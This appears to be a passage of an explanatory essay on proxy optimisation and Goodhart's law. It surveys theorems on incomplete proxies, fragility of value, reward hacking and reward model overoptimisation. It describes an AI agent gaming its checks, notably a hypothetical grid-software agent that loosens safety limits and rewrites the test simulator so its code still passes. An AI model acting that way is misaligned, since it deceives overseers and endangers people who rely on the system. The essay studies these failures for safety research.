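The first theorem establishes that the omitted features end up at their minimums, but not how bad that is, and it need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition. For any level of true value, the set of states that are worth at least that much and that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. This means that the set includes its own edges and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, a world pushed far enough in any direction is either ruled out by the cost function or worse than the chosen level.

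The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarises the paper's sufficient conditions for this: returns to every feature diminish towards zero, a feature's cost and value do not depend on the levels of the other features, and a unit of any feature always costs at least some fixed amount.

Their main theorem is that compactness holds if and only if incomplete proxies can do unlimited damage. The damage is unlimited in the sense that, for any level of true value, any proxy that omits something and any feature it omits, that feature's lower bound can be set low enough that maximising the proxy brings true value down to that level or below, whatever route the agent takes.

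In an example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a world contains happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and its true value is *x* + *y*. A state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20 and neither *x* nor *y* is negative. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises happiness alone. It ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a true value of 4.25.

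If the bound is lowered below zero, beauty can become negative, meaning the world can be ugly. With a lower bound of −2, the agent ends with happiness at 4.30 and a true value of 2.30. With a lower bound of −10, happiness reaches 4.32 and true value is −5.68. The agent gives up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and it would keep making this trade for as long as the bound allowed.

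Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition to imply that maximising the proxy makes anything worse. It holds in the original example, where the lower bounds are zero. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Beauty cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage. The theorem shows only that there would be harm if the lower bounds were low enough, and in the actual world they may not be.

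Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement in the theorem and discuss it afterwards. They are less careful in the introduction, where they say that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy, from any starting state, eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off. Neth's objection seems right when applied to that claim, but it does not affect the theorem.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out every measure of true value that has a floor. If no state can be worth less than zero, for example, the set of states worth at least zero, which has to be compact, is everything the cost function allows. That set has no lower limit in any direction, so it is not compact. But a proxy can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth squeezes *x* + *y* into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that keeps all states in the same order. Compactness then fails,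 but the best state and the state the agent ends in stay the same. Neth adds that value without limits causes well-known problems in the theory of choice under uncertainty, which is a reason not to make it part of the condition.

In other cases, compactness fails and the proxy does no harm. Suppose that happiness and beauty together can be at most 5, true value is happiness plus twice beauty, and the agent maximises beauty. Because returns are constant, every unit the agent moves from happiness to beauty raises true value by 1. With a lower bound of zero for happiness, the agent ends at a true value of 10, the best attainable. With a lower bound of −100, it would end at 110.

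### Two conditions about balance

In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions that compare the agent's final state directly with something better.

*Minimal Balance* requires every feasible state with the highest true value to have at least one omitted feature above its minimum. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum, so under Minimal Balance the agent cannot end in any of those states.

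Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining, in which each feature is a party with a claim on a fixed budget. The true value function describes the best deal among all the parties, and the proxy describes the deal that some of them would reach without the others. A good deal would not leave all the absent parties with nothing. The analogy is suggestive, but a feature has no claim to a share merely because it is good, and sometimes it is best to give a feature up entirely. In one of Neth's examples, the omitted feature uses eight times as much of the budget as the other and is worth half as much. The best state has none of it, so optimising a proxy that ignores it loses nothing.

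Minimal Balance has firmer support when returns diminish, because it then requires only that the first unit of some omitted feature be worth more, for its cost, than the last unit of what the proxy counts. At the agent's final allocation in the happiness-and-beauty example, a small part of the budget would buy 19 times as much true value if spent on beauty. With square-root returns, the first unit is always worth more for its cost, because its value per million grows without limit as spending approaches zero. So the condition seems very likely to hold when the omitted feature is important.

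*Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the agent worse off than if it had done nothing. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state, so the feature cannot be at its minimum there.

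Actual Balance holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if both start at 2. Neth's own example is again a university department, where no number of papers can make up for letting their significance fall to the minimum.

Neither condition requires true value to be a precise quantity. Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires a ranking, which may have gaps. Someone who doubts that welfare or beauty can be expressed as a number can therefore accept both conditions. Compactness does depend on the numbers, and rescaling them can make it fail even if the ranking stays the same.

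The drawback of Actual Balance is that it comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem shows that the omitted features end at their minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than the present. It is useful because it gives an agent something to check, namely whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. A health service that counts only treatments can check this without a theory of value, by asking what would happen if its patients stopped trusting their doctors.

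Neth links the condition to Chesterton's fence, the principle that a reformer should not remove a fence until he knows why somebody put it there. On this view, the present is at least somewhat balanced, and things are the way they are for some reason. This empirical claim about the starting point can be false. The start with both features at 2, for example, uses only 8 of the 20 units in the budget. Where people have neglected or wasted that much, even a crude proxy can beat doing nothing.

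Whether an agent loses by maximising the proxy can also depend on the size of the budget. If the limit in the example rises from 20 to 100, maximising happiness leads to a true value of 6.63 instead of 4.25, so an agent that starts with both features at 3 now gains. But the best attainable value rises much more, from 6.64 to 11.29, so the agent falls further short of it than before.

### Ideal and actual proxy loss

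Neth defines a proxy loss for each of these two comparisons. Ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best attainable state minus the true value of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss replaces the best attainable state with the starting state. For the original budget of 20, the results are as follows.

| Happiness and beauty at the start | True value at the start | Best attainable | At the proxy's maximum | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
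|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6.00 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 4.00 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss, because the starting state cannot be better than the best one. Minimal Balance guarantees that ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance guarantees the same for actual loss. If several states share the highest proxy score, Neth suggests using the worst of them.

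Ideal loss is the most that an agent should give up to find out what it really values and maximise that instead of the proxy. If the agent in the example gives up 2 to do this, it ends with 4.64, which is still better than 4.25. An agent that has only the proxy can use actual loss to decide whether to maximise the proxy or leave things alone.

But leaving things alone is rarely the only alternative. Suppose the agent that starts with both features at 2 uses up its spare resources before it takes any from beauty. It first raises happiness to 4 and leaves beauty at 2, which brings true value to 6. Then it gives up both units of beauty for another quarter of a unit of happiness, and true value falls to 4.25. Its actual loss is negative because true value started at 4, yet the agent would have done far better if it had stopped when true value reached 6. Neither kind of loss measures the drop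 from 6 to 4.25.

The size of a loss, unlike the balance conditions, depends on how the agent measures true value. On Neth's S-shaped scale from 0 to 1, the best state is worth 0.999 and the state that maximises the proxy is worth 0.986. The agent still ends in the wrong state, but the ideal loss is only about 1% of the range. Whether "proxy failure" is a catastrophe or a nuisance therefore depends on how much the omitted features matter, which can't be determined from either balance condition.

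### Partial starvation

Few real agents pursue a measure and nothing else. Economists have studied the milder case since 1991, when Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy. A teacher whose pay depends on arithmetic scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity, but probably still some.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluator checks only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how much the evaluation, rather than the real aim, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives every dimension 1 − λ of its true weight, and the checked ones get extra weight from the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that, with diminishing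 returns, unchecked dimensions never get more effort than they should, and overall quality is always below the best possible. If the first bit of effort on an unchecked dimension is extremely productive, the agent will neglect that dimension but still put some effort into it. Otherwise, the agent may abandon it.

The theorem supports the paper's conclusion that the distortion is structural and not a bug that someone could fix, but it gives only the direction of the distortion, not its size, which can be tiny. In the example of clinics and schools, if the evaluation rewards clinics at their true weight, a council that cares even moderately about what it cannot measure avoids most of the loss. If λ is 0.1, the council spends 55 million on clinics and loses about 0.1% of the attainable value. If λ is 0.5, it spends 80 million and loses 5%. At 0.9 it spends 99 million and loses 23%, and if it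 considers only the measure, it loses 29%.

Wang and Huang expect this problem to get worse as AI agents gain more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds something new to get right. If all pairs interact, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred give at least 5,050, while evaluators may be able to check only one per tool. If all these dimensions were equally valuable and had square-root returns, an agent that put all its effort into the checked ones would achieve 43% of the attainable value with ten tools and 14% with a hundred. These percentages depend heavily on the assumption of equal value. Many pairs probably interact in ways that hardly matter, and the proportion that matters could fall as the number of tools grows.

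An omitted feature can also survive because increasing the proxy depends on it. A department that maximises its paper count will not deprive its staff of all sleep, since exhausted people write fewer papers. The first theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every feature uses up resources, so that reducing one always frees resources for another. Cutting sleep does not free any when it leads to fewer papers. However, this protects sleep only up to the level that is best for writing papers. The department still has an incentive to cut anything beyond that, such as an evening with the children.

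### When does the turn come?

These theorems all describe the end state of maximisation, but not how long it takes to reach. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and replies that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. An agent may also never reach that end state, since it may lack the power to deplete the omitted features, or other events may keep replenishing them. The model doesn't include such events or rival agents, and Neth treats uncertainty only briefly, by interpreting each feature as an expected amount.

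The theorems also mainly cover proxies that omit features. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which a proxy that includes every feature but weighs them wrongly is catastrophic too. But Neth extends the first theorem to proxies that merely correlate with what matters. Suppose an agent cares only about *x* but measures *y*, because the two have usually gone together. If both use the same resources, maximising *y* drives *x* to its minimum. This is one reason a correlation that held for years can vanish once somebody optimises for the proxy.

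True value may fall without rising first. A town that already splits its money evenly between clinics and schools loses value with the first million it moves from schools to clinics. True value starts to fall at the point where a little more money would do equal good in either place. To find that point, the council would have to know what schools are worth, which it could not measure in the first place. Neth's most modest remedy, to stop once things are getting worse, has the same problem, because somebody has to notice that they are.

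Suppose that in a second town schools matter three times as much, so true value is √*x* + 3√*y* and peaks when clinics get 10 million rather than the first town's 50 million. If both towns now spend 30 million on clinics, both have a proxy score of 5.48 and can raise it by spending more. More spending would also raise true value in the first town, but in the second town the last 20 million has already lowered it.

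## How exact a model of value has to be

A council that regrets losing its schools can add schools to its proxy, then parks and quiet streets, until the proxy covers nearly everything it wants. According to the fragility thesis, that may still not be enough, because a powerful agent that maximises a nearly correct description of value can produce a world with almost no value.

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that the long-run future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless something that has inherited human morals in reliable detail shapes it. He would be happy with an unfamiliar future, such as a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and whose lives he could never understand. But if the inheritance fails, he expects the future to be dull and pointless.

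Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have almost all of human value but lack one part. The first lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. The second cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what those feelings refer to, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but puts no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He admits he doesn't know whether the third is possible.

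The essay leans on years of his earlier posts and doesn't set out the whole argument, but it seems to need four premises.

1. Some parts of value are irreplaceable. If one of them is missing, the others lose nearly all their worth.
2. These parts come from the particular history of human evolution, and intelligence alone does not produce them.
3. A powerful agent brings about what it values, and other valuable things do not appear by themselves.
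4. An agent with the wrong values has no reason to correct them.

Boredom illustrates the second premise. An efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful, then repeats the best option it has found. Humans also want novelty for its own sake, a trait that happened to evolve and that an efficient agent doesn't need.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which does not hold for every part of value. In the earlier example of 100 equally valued goods, an agent whose proxy left out ten of them lost very little. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he claims only that more than one possible "single blow" would shatter everything. The third premise has exceptions too. A commenter on *On the fragility of values*, a forum post about the thesis, points out that people today produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. Valuable things could also be by-products, though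 it would be rash to count on it.

### One wrong state can be enough

Cross and colleagues express the thesis as theorems. Their optimiser starts with a probability for every state of the world and shifts probability towards states with high scores. With zero power it changes nothing. As its power rises, the expected score never falls, and as its power grows without limit, the probability of ending near the highest score approaches one. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each starting probability by *e*^(power × score) and rescales the results to add up to one.

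A proxy is *catastrophic* if pursuing it with unlimited power brings expected true value down to that of the worst state, whatever the starting probabilities and the optimiser. It is *η-catastrophic* if expected true value ends at or below some level η. A proxy that leads some optimisers to disaster and others to a good state doesn't count as catastrophic. The term is also relative, because the worst available state might be tolerable.

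In the simplest version, there are finitely many states. Each has a true value and a proxy score, both between 0 (the worst imaginable) and 1 (the best imaginable), and the two differ on at most a share β of the states. If no state has a true value of 1 and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β is large enough to allow a single error. One such proxy gives the worst state a score of 1 and matches the true value everywhere else, so the worst state has the highest score.

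Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an agent controls a switch for each.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is exactly right about three of the four settings, but an agent that maximises it chooses the fourth and crashes the trains. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, so a proxy that leads to a crash could pass a test that allows an error rate of one in a million.

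If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs more errors, because it also has to mark down every perfect state. With 50 perfect states out of 1,000, and at least three different levels of true value, it needs 51 errors. A proxy whose only error is to score the worst state as perfect isn't catastrophic by the definition, but it leaves 51 states tied for first place, and an optimiser may still choose the worst one.

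In a second version, the states form a continuum, like the possible positions of atoms in a box, and scores change continuously from one state to the next. A proxy now passes the test if the probability that it differs from true value by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. It follows true value closely almost everywhere but has a spike at the worst state, thin enough that random tests rarely land on it. Testing that exact state would expose the spike, but a proxy with a spike at a nearby state could still pass and do nearly as much damage.

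### What "nearly right" means

These results depend on measuring a proxy's accuracy by how often it is wrong. The railway proxy is wrong only once, but that error spans the full range of the scale.

Suppose instead that a proxy is never off by more than δ in any state. However hard the agent optimises, its choice is then worth at most 2δ less than the best state, because the proxy can overrate the chosen state by at most δ and underrate the best one by at most δ. If every error were at most 0.1, the railway agent would end with a setting worth at least 0.7. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that an agent maximising true value plus some other function will still produce a good world, provided that the other function is small compared with true value. The post concludes that values are fragile while somebody is defining them but fairly robust afterwards.

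A model of value can be approximate, as long as it is roughly right about every state the agent can reach. This is hard to check, because a random sample of states gives a good estimate of how often the model is wrong but little information about how wrong it can be.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it is in the weights or in the list of things that count. The table uses the same 100 goods, with a budget of 100, and two versions of value. In the first, value is still the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent. In the second, it is their geometric mean (the hundredth root of all the amounts multiplied together), so spending nothing on any one good makes everything worthless, as in Yudkowsky's first premise. For each version, the table gives the share of the attainable value that the agent gets by maximising a flawed proxy of the same form as the true value.

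| Flaw in the proxy | Goods add up | Goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weights 20% too high, half 20% too low | 98% | 98% |
| Half the weights 50% too high, half 50% too low | 89% | 87% |
| One good omitted | 99.5% | 0% |
| Ten goods omitted | 95% | 0% |

Moderate errors in the weights do little harm in both versions, because returns diminish and the agent still spends something on every good. Omitting a good also does little harm if the values of the goods are added together, but it is disastrous if they are multiplied. How exact a model has to be therefore depends first on whether it omits a good whose value multiplies that of the others. Neth's balance conditions impose a similar requirement.

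Cross and colleagues' third theorem, which might seem to contradict this, concerns proxies that rise with every attribute people care about and go wrong only in how they trade one attribute against another. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Its purchases lie on a frontier where more of one means less of the other. By the theorem, if even one point on the frontier is worth η or less, some proxy of this kind is η-catastrophic. An agent optimising one such proxy would give up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

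But the theorem allows any trade-off, including a proxy that gives satisfaction almost no weight, which is nearly the same as omitting it. So it doesn't show that slightly wrong weights do serious harm. The proxy also guarantees that the agent ends on the frontier and wastes nothing. The agent could reach the very worst state only if the frontier contained a state that was not better in every respect than even one other state, and Cross and colleagues consider such cases unnatural.

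Slightly wrong weights are most dangerous when returns do not diminish, because the agent then spends everything on whichever attribute the proxy favours. Even then, that attribute is nearly as good a use of the money as the best one, because the weights are only slightly wrong.

### Existence and likelihood

All three theorems show that at least one proxy that would pass the test is catastrophic, but they don't give the chance of ending up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. To calculate the chance, they would need a probability for each possible proxy. They consider giving simpler proxies higher probabilities, but how simple a proxy is depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable language can make any given proxy as likely or unlikely as one wants.

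An invented example gives some idea of how ordinary mistakes might affect the result. Suppose there are 1,000 states, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The proxy scores match the true values except in a few randomly chosen states, where they are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent picks the state with the highest score. With one error, it gets a true value of about 0.85 on average, because nine times out of ten the false score is too low to win. With 10 errors, the average falls to about 0.61. With 100 errors, some false score almost certainly beats every true one, and the average is about 0.45, the same as choosing a state at random.

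Random errors therefore tend to lead to a random state, not the worst one. Here a random state is mediocre, but it would be a disaster if nearly all states were worthless, as Yudkowsky thinks they are. He describes a universe without human values as "moral noise". How fragile value is therefore depends partly on how good the average state is among all those a powerful agent could bring about.

### How much a safe proxy has to contain

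In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a theorem that assumes an average state is bad. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. A designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

They measure performance against two baselines. The first is the best an agent could do without any information about the world or about what the designer wants. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a very capable agent maximises an arbitrary score. They assume that this is much worse, because the agent may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two, so the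 danger comes from an agent that is competent at maximising the wrong score.

One example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective is to have few power cuts and write code that passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after spotting them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

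The theorem gives a minimum for the information about true value that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could produce it if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be. Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. *D* roughly reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome, so it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number of fallbacks the designer must supply is roughly 1/*p*, because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible.

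In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If *q* is the share of outcomes that are safe and *v* is the required chance of ending in a safe one, then

*D* = *v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))

For example, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, the designer wants at least an even chance, and each outcome has one chance in a million of being attainable, *D* is about 4. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent, with all its data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But *D* depends on how much information it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than it takes to describe one in full. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes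 are astronomically rare.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human values clearly don't fit this assumption. A person who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts, and a short rule can exclude a vast number of bad outcomes. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, which is unrelated to the values of other clusters. They expect clustering to help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a cluster may be no easier to reach than a single outcome.

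That seems right for narrow clusters. But a broad cluster, such as all the futures in which the grid keeps running under human control, might be attainable most of the time, so the designer would need few fallbacks. The theorems also assume that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good. But the grid's operators already have a state they find acceptable, and it is attainable because they are in it. The theorems make a good case that a fixed objective can be dangerous if safe outcomes are rare and unrelated, but they don't show how closely the real world fits that description.

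### A weak optimiser can use a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues pair this result with a more hopeful one, which they call Goldilocks' law. Here the agent weighs its proxy score against how far it departs from its default behaviour, which is the best it can do without information. However little information about true value the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit gives a better result than the default when optimised with the right amount of pressure. This requires only that some of the default policies may turn out better than others.

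In the proof, the proxy is a small fraction of true value plus a lot of independent noise. The noise gives a slight push towards higher scores no consistent direction, but the push still raises true value a little on average. Like Cross and colleagues' result that some accurate proxies ruin a strong optimiser, this is an existence result. It shows that some poor proxies help a weak optimiser, and the gain may be tiny.

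The limited agent in this theorem is mathematically a Boltzmann optimiser that starts from its default behaviour, so the railway proxy can serve as a test. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, expected true value is 0.50. It falls to 0.49 at a power of 1, 0.26 at 10 and 0.11 at 20. Even slight optimisation lowers expected true value here because, with only four settings, one large error outweighs three correct scores.

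The same error is less harmful in a larger world. Suppose 999 states have random true values between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy is right about all of them. Another state is worth 0, but the proxy scores it 1. The agent looks at some of the states at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score.

| States examined | Chance of choosing the worst state | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
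| 10 | 1% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

This proxy is catastrophic in Cross and colleagues' sense, yet an agent that examines 30 states gets almost all the available value. It still runs a 3% risk of the worst outcome, which may be far too high if that outcome is the end of civilisation. The table also assumes that the agent searches blindly. An agent that can work out where its proxy is highest will go straight there. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to build agents that do not maximise, such as quantilizers, which choose at random among high-scoring options.

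Marklund and colleagues point out another way to avoid their theorem's conclusion. The theorem covers only objectives that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the world, and a designer who can watch the agent and answer its questions has less to specify in advance.

### If there is no single true value

The argument so far has assumed that there is a true value that the proxy can fail to match. Charlie Steiner denies this in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a series on AI systems that learn human values. People are physical systems, and anyone who wants to infer their values has to choose a way of modelling them. Several models may fit the same person acceptably but yield different values. Steiner thinks that even with complete knowledge of a person's brain, there might be no further fact to settle which values are the real ones.

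In the usual picture, which he calls Absolute Goodhart, human values are an almost infinitely small target and missing it is terrible, so trying to learn them looks doomed. He proposes replacing this picture with Relative Goodhart, in which people can compare inferred values only with other inferred values. The learner then has to land somewhere in what he calls "the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us" rather than hit a single point.

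Much of the original worry remains after this change. Steiner observes that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law are cases where people were wrong about what optimising the proxy would do. Trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring in may find them tearing litter into smaller pieces, which is not what the trainers wanted under any reasonable model of them.

The theorems also survive, because they don't require one of the two functions to be uniquely true, and they apply equally well to two acceptable accounts of the same person. For example, on one account she might value discoveries, and on another she might value the feeling of discovery. In ordinary life the two agree closely, since she gets the feeling mostly by discovering things. An agent that maximised the feeling would give it to her without any discoveries, and that world would be nearly worthless on the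 first account. On Steiner's view, it may be a mistake to ask which account is correct, but there is still something wrong with pushing the world into a state where they disagree so badly.

Steiner lists three kinds of bad behaviour that remain. A value learner could model people in a way they would object to, settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike, or push the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. He rejects the hope that an indescribable paradise lies among the strange states where the models disagree. The first two kinds depend on people's preferences about how others should interpret them, which the learner must infer in the same uncertain way, and Steiner accepts this circularity.

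On his view, a model of value can be less exact in ordinary conditions, where small differences between acceptable models hardly matter. In extreme conditions, more exactness would not help, because there may be nothing further to be exact about, and he advises avoiding those conditions. A commenter on the post objects that the future will differ from the past anyway, especially if people want new technologies, so sometimes every available option is unfamiliar.

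## When optimisation leaves the conditions the model was built for

A model violation is a situation in which the assumptions behind a model of value no longer hold. People test such models, if at all, on cases they have already met. The department's belief that good research ends in papers, for example, comes from years in which nobody published seventy of them. Optimisation tends to cause model violations because very high scores are rare, so an agent that looks for them ends up where it has the fewest past cases to go by. Mistakes also last longest there, because a model that overrates only strange options can look sound for years, while somebody would probably notice if it overrated ordinary ones.

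*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a language model can answer a question in three ways. The proxy score is 60% real acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the third answer has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | How often it occurs | Acceptability (true value) | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
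| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

With these frequencies, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with true value, so most people would call it a good proxy. A single answer is worth 0.74 on average. If an agent generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84. If it generates 100, they will usually include the third kind of answer, and the average drops to 0.47.

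### The best of more and more samples

In an example of Garrabrant's, true value rises and then falls as optimisation increases, even though every score is correct and no option is odd. Each option is a point on a plane, with its proxy score as the horizontal coordinate and its true value as the vertical one. Both follow bell curves, and they are correlated, but limits on what is possible keep every option within a circle around the origin. The agent examines some points at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score.

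The table shows the results for a circle of radius 3. Before the circle cuts off the outermost points, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

| Points examined | Typical highest proxy score | Average true value at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.12 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.48 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 2.69 | 1.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.55 |
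| 1,000,000,000 | 3.00 | 0.04 |

At first, the agent raises both the proxy score and the true value because the two are correlated. Near the edge of the circle, the boundary limits the true value of points with high proxy scores. A point with a proxy score of 2.9 cannot have a true value above 0.77, and the only point with a score of 3 has a true value of exactly zero. An agent that searches hard enough therefore does no better than one that picks a point at random.

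This differs from the optimizer's curse, and the correction for that curse does not work here. An agent that treated the gap between the coordinates as bell-curve noise would multiply each score by 0.8. It would then expect the point at the edge to have a true value of 2.4 and would still choose it.

### Two kinds of extremal failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the agent has learned a simplified version, such as a straight line where the real curve bends. The missing terms are tiny in the ordinary range but large outside it. In a *change of regime*, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. An instrument can also cause a change of regime if it reads too low whenever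 the wind is stronger than it was built for.

Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", had a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. A basketball coach who had watched only players between six and seven feet tall, and assumed that ability kept rising with height, would have expected Wadlow to be the best player in history.

Watching another thousand ordinary players would not have helped the coach. Under pure model insufficiency, a vast number of ordinary cases could in principle reveal the bend, because they lie on the same curve as the extreme ones. Under a change of regime, no number of ordinary cases could. The extreme cases are the useful ones, and few of them occur by chance. In Garrabrant's example, true value starts to fall at a score of a little over 2.1, and only about one point in 1,800 scores above 2.5.

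### Raising a symptom

Causal failures arise when the agent acts on the world to raise its proxy.

Suppose that parents who love reading own more books and have children who read better, but the books themselves have no effect on the children's reading. In a town's records, children in homes with 50 more books score 10 points higher on a reading test. A council can find good readers by looking for homes with many books. But if it sends 50 books to every home, it will expect scores to rise by 10 points, and they will stay the same. If it instead brings every home up to 200 books, scores will still stay the same, and the council will no longer be able to use the number of books to find good readers, because every home will have the same number.

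Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. They also describe interventions on a shared cause. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills may raise their scores on two tests. The remaining differences between pupils then come from other things, so a score on one test predicts the other less well. The pupils may be no worse off, but the teacher can't rely on the old relationship when deciding what to do next.

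A causal failure can happen even when the model starts out accurate. Someone who uses a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds to place windmills can build so many in one area that the windmills slow the wind and make the map wrong.

Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. The usual example is that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. A government might try to lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher. Once workers and employers expect the inflation, they build it into wages, and unemployment goes back up. A model fitted to data from the old policy would not have predicted this, however much data it had, unless it also described how people form their expectations.

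### Uncertain inputs and uncertain structure

Careful analysts usually vary each of a model's inputs over a plausible range, often thousands of times at random, to see how much the answer changes. This accounts for uncertainty about the input values (parameter uncertainty), but not for uncertainty about whether the model has the right form, variables and causes (structural uncertainty).

In Garrabrant's example, an agent has records of 800 options with scores between −1 and 1. In that range, true value is very close to 0.8 times the score, plus noise. The agent fits a straight line and gets a slope of 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.88. It then uses the line to estimate the value of an option with a score of 3, whose true value is zero. Varying the slope over the interval gives estimates from 2.2 to 2.6, so the agent concludes that the option is excellent and that its estimate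 is quite precise. With a hundred times as many records of the same kind, the estimates would run from 2.38 to 2.42.

Varying the slope could not have revealed this, because every run used a straight line. If the agent lets the line bend by adding a term for the cube of the score, the same 800 records are compatible with a true value anywhere between about −5 and 10 at a score of 3. The records contain almost no information about the true value there, and the forecast looked precise only because the agent assumed a straight line.

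The two kinds of uncertainty are not always clearly separate. The council with the books could vary the effect of 50 books between 5 and 15 points, and sending them would come out as the best choice in every run. If it included zero in the range, some runs would cover the case where the books are only a symptom. But the council would have to think of that possibility first, and it would find no hint of it in its records, which show a strong and steady relationship.

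### Measuring the turn in language models

The turn is hard to observe because real proxies rarely come with a known true value to compare them with. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, the AI stand-ins for human preferences. Measuring how the quality of answers changes would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true value.

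The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a language model's answers increasingly hard for a high score from a proxy, and separately scored the same answers with the gold model.

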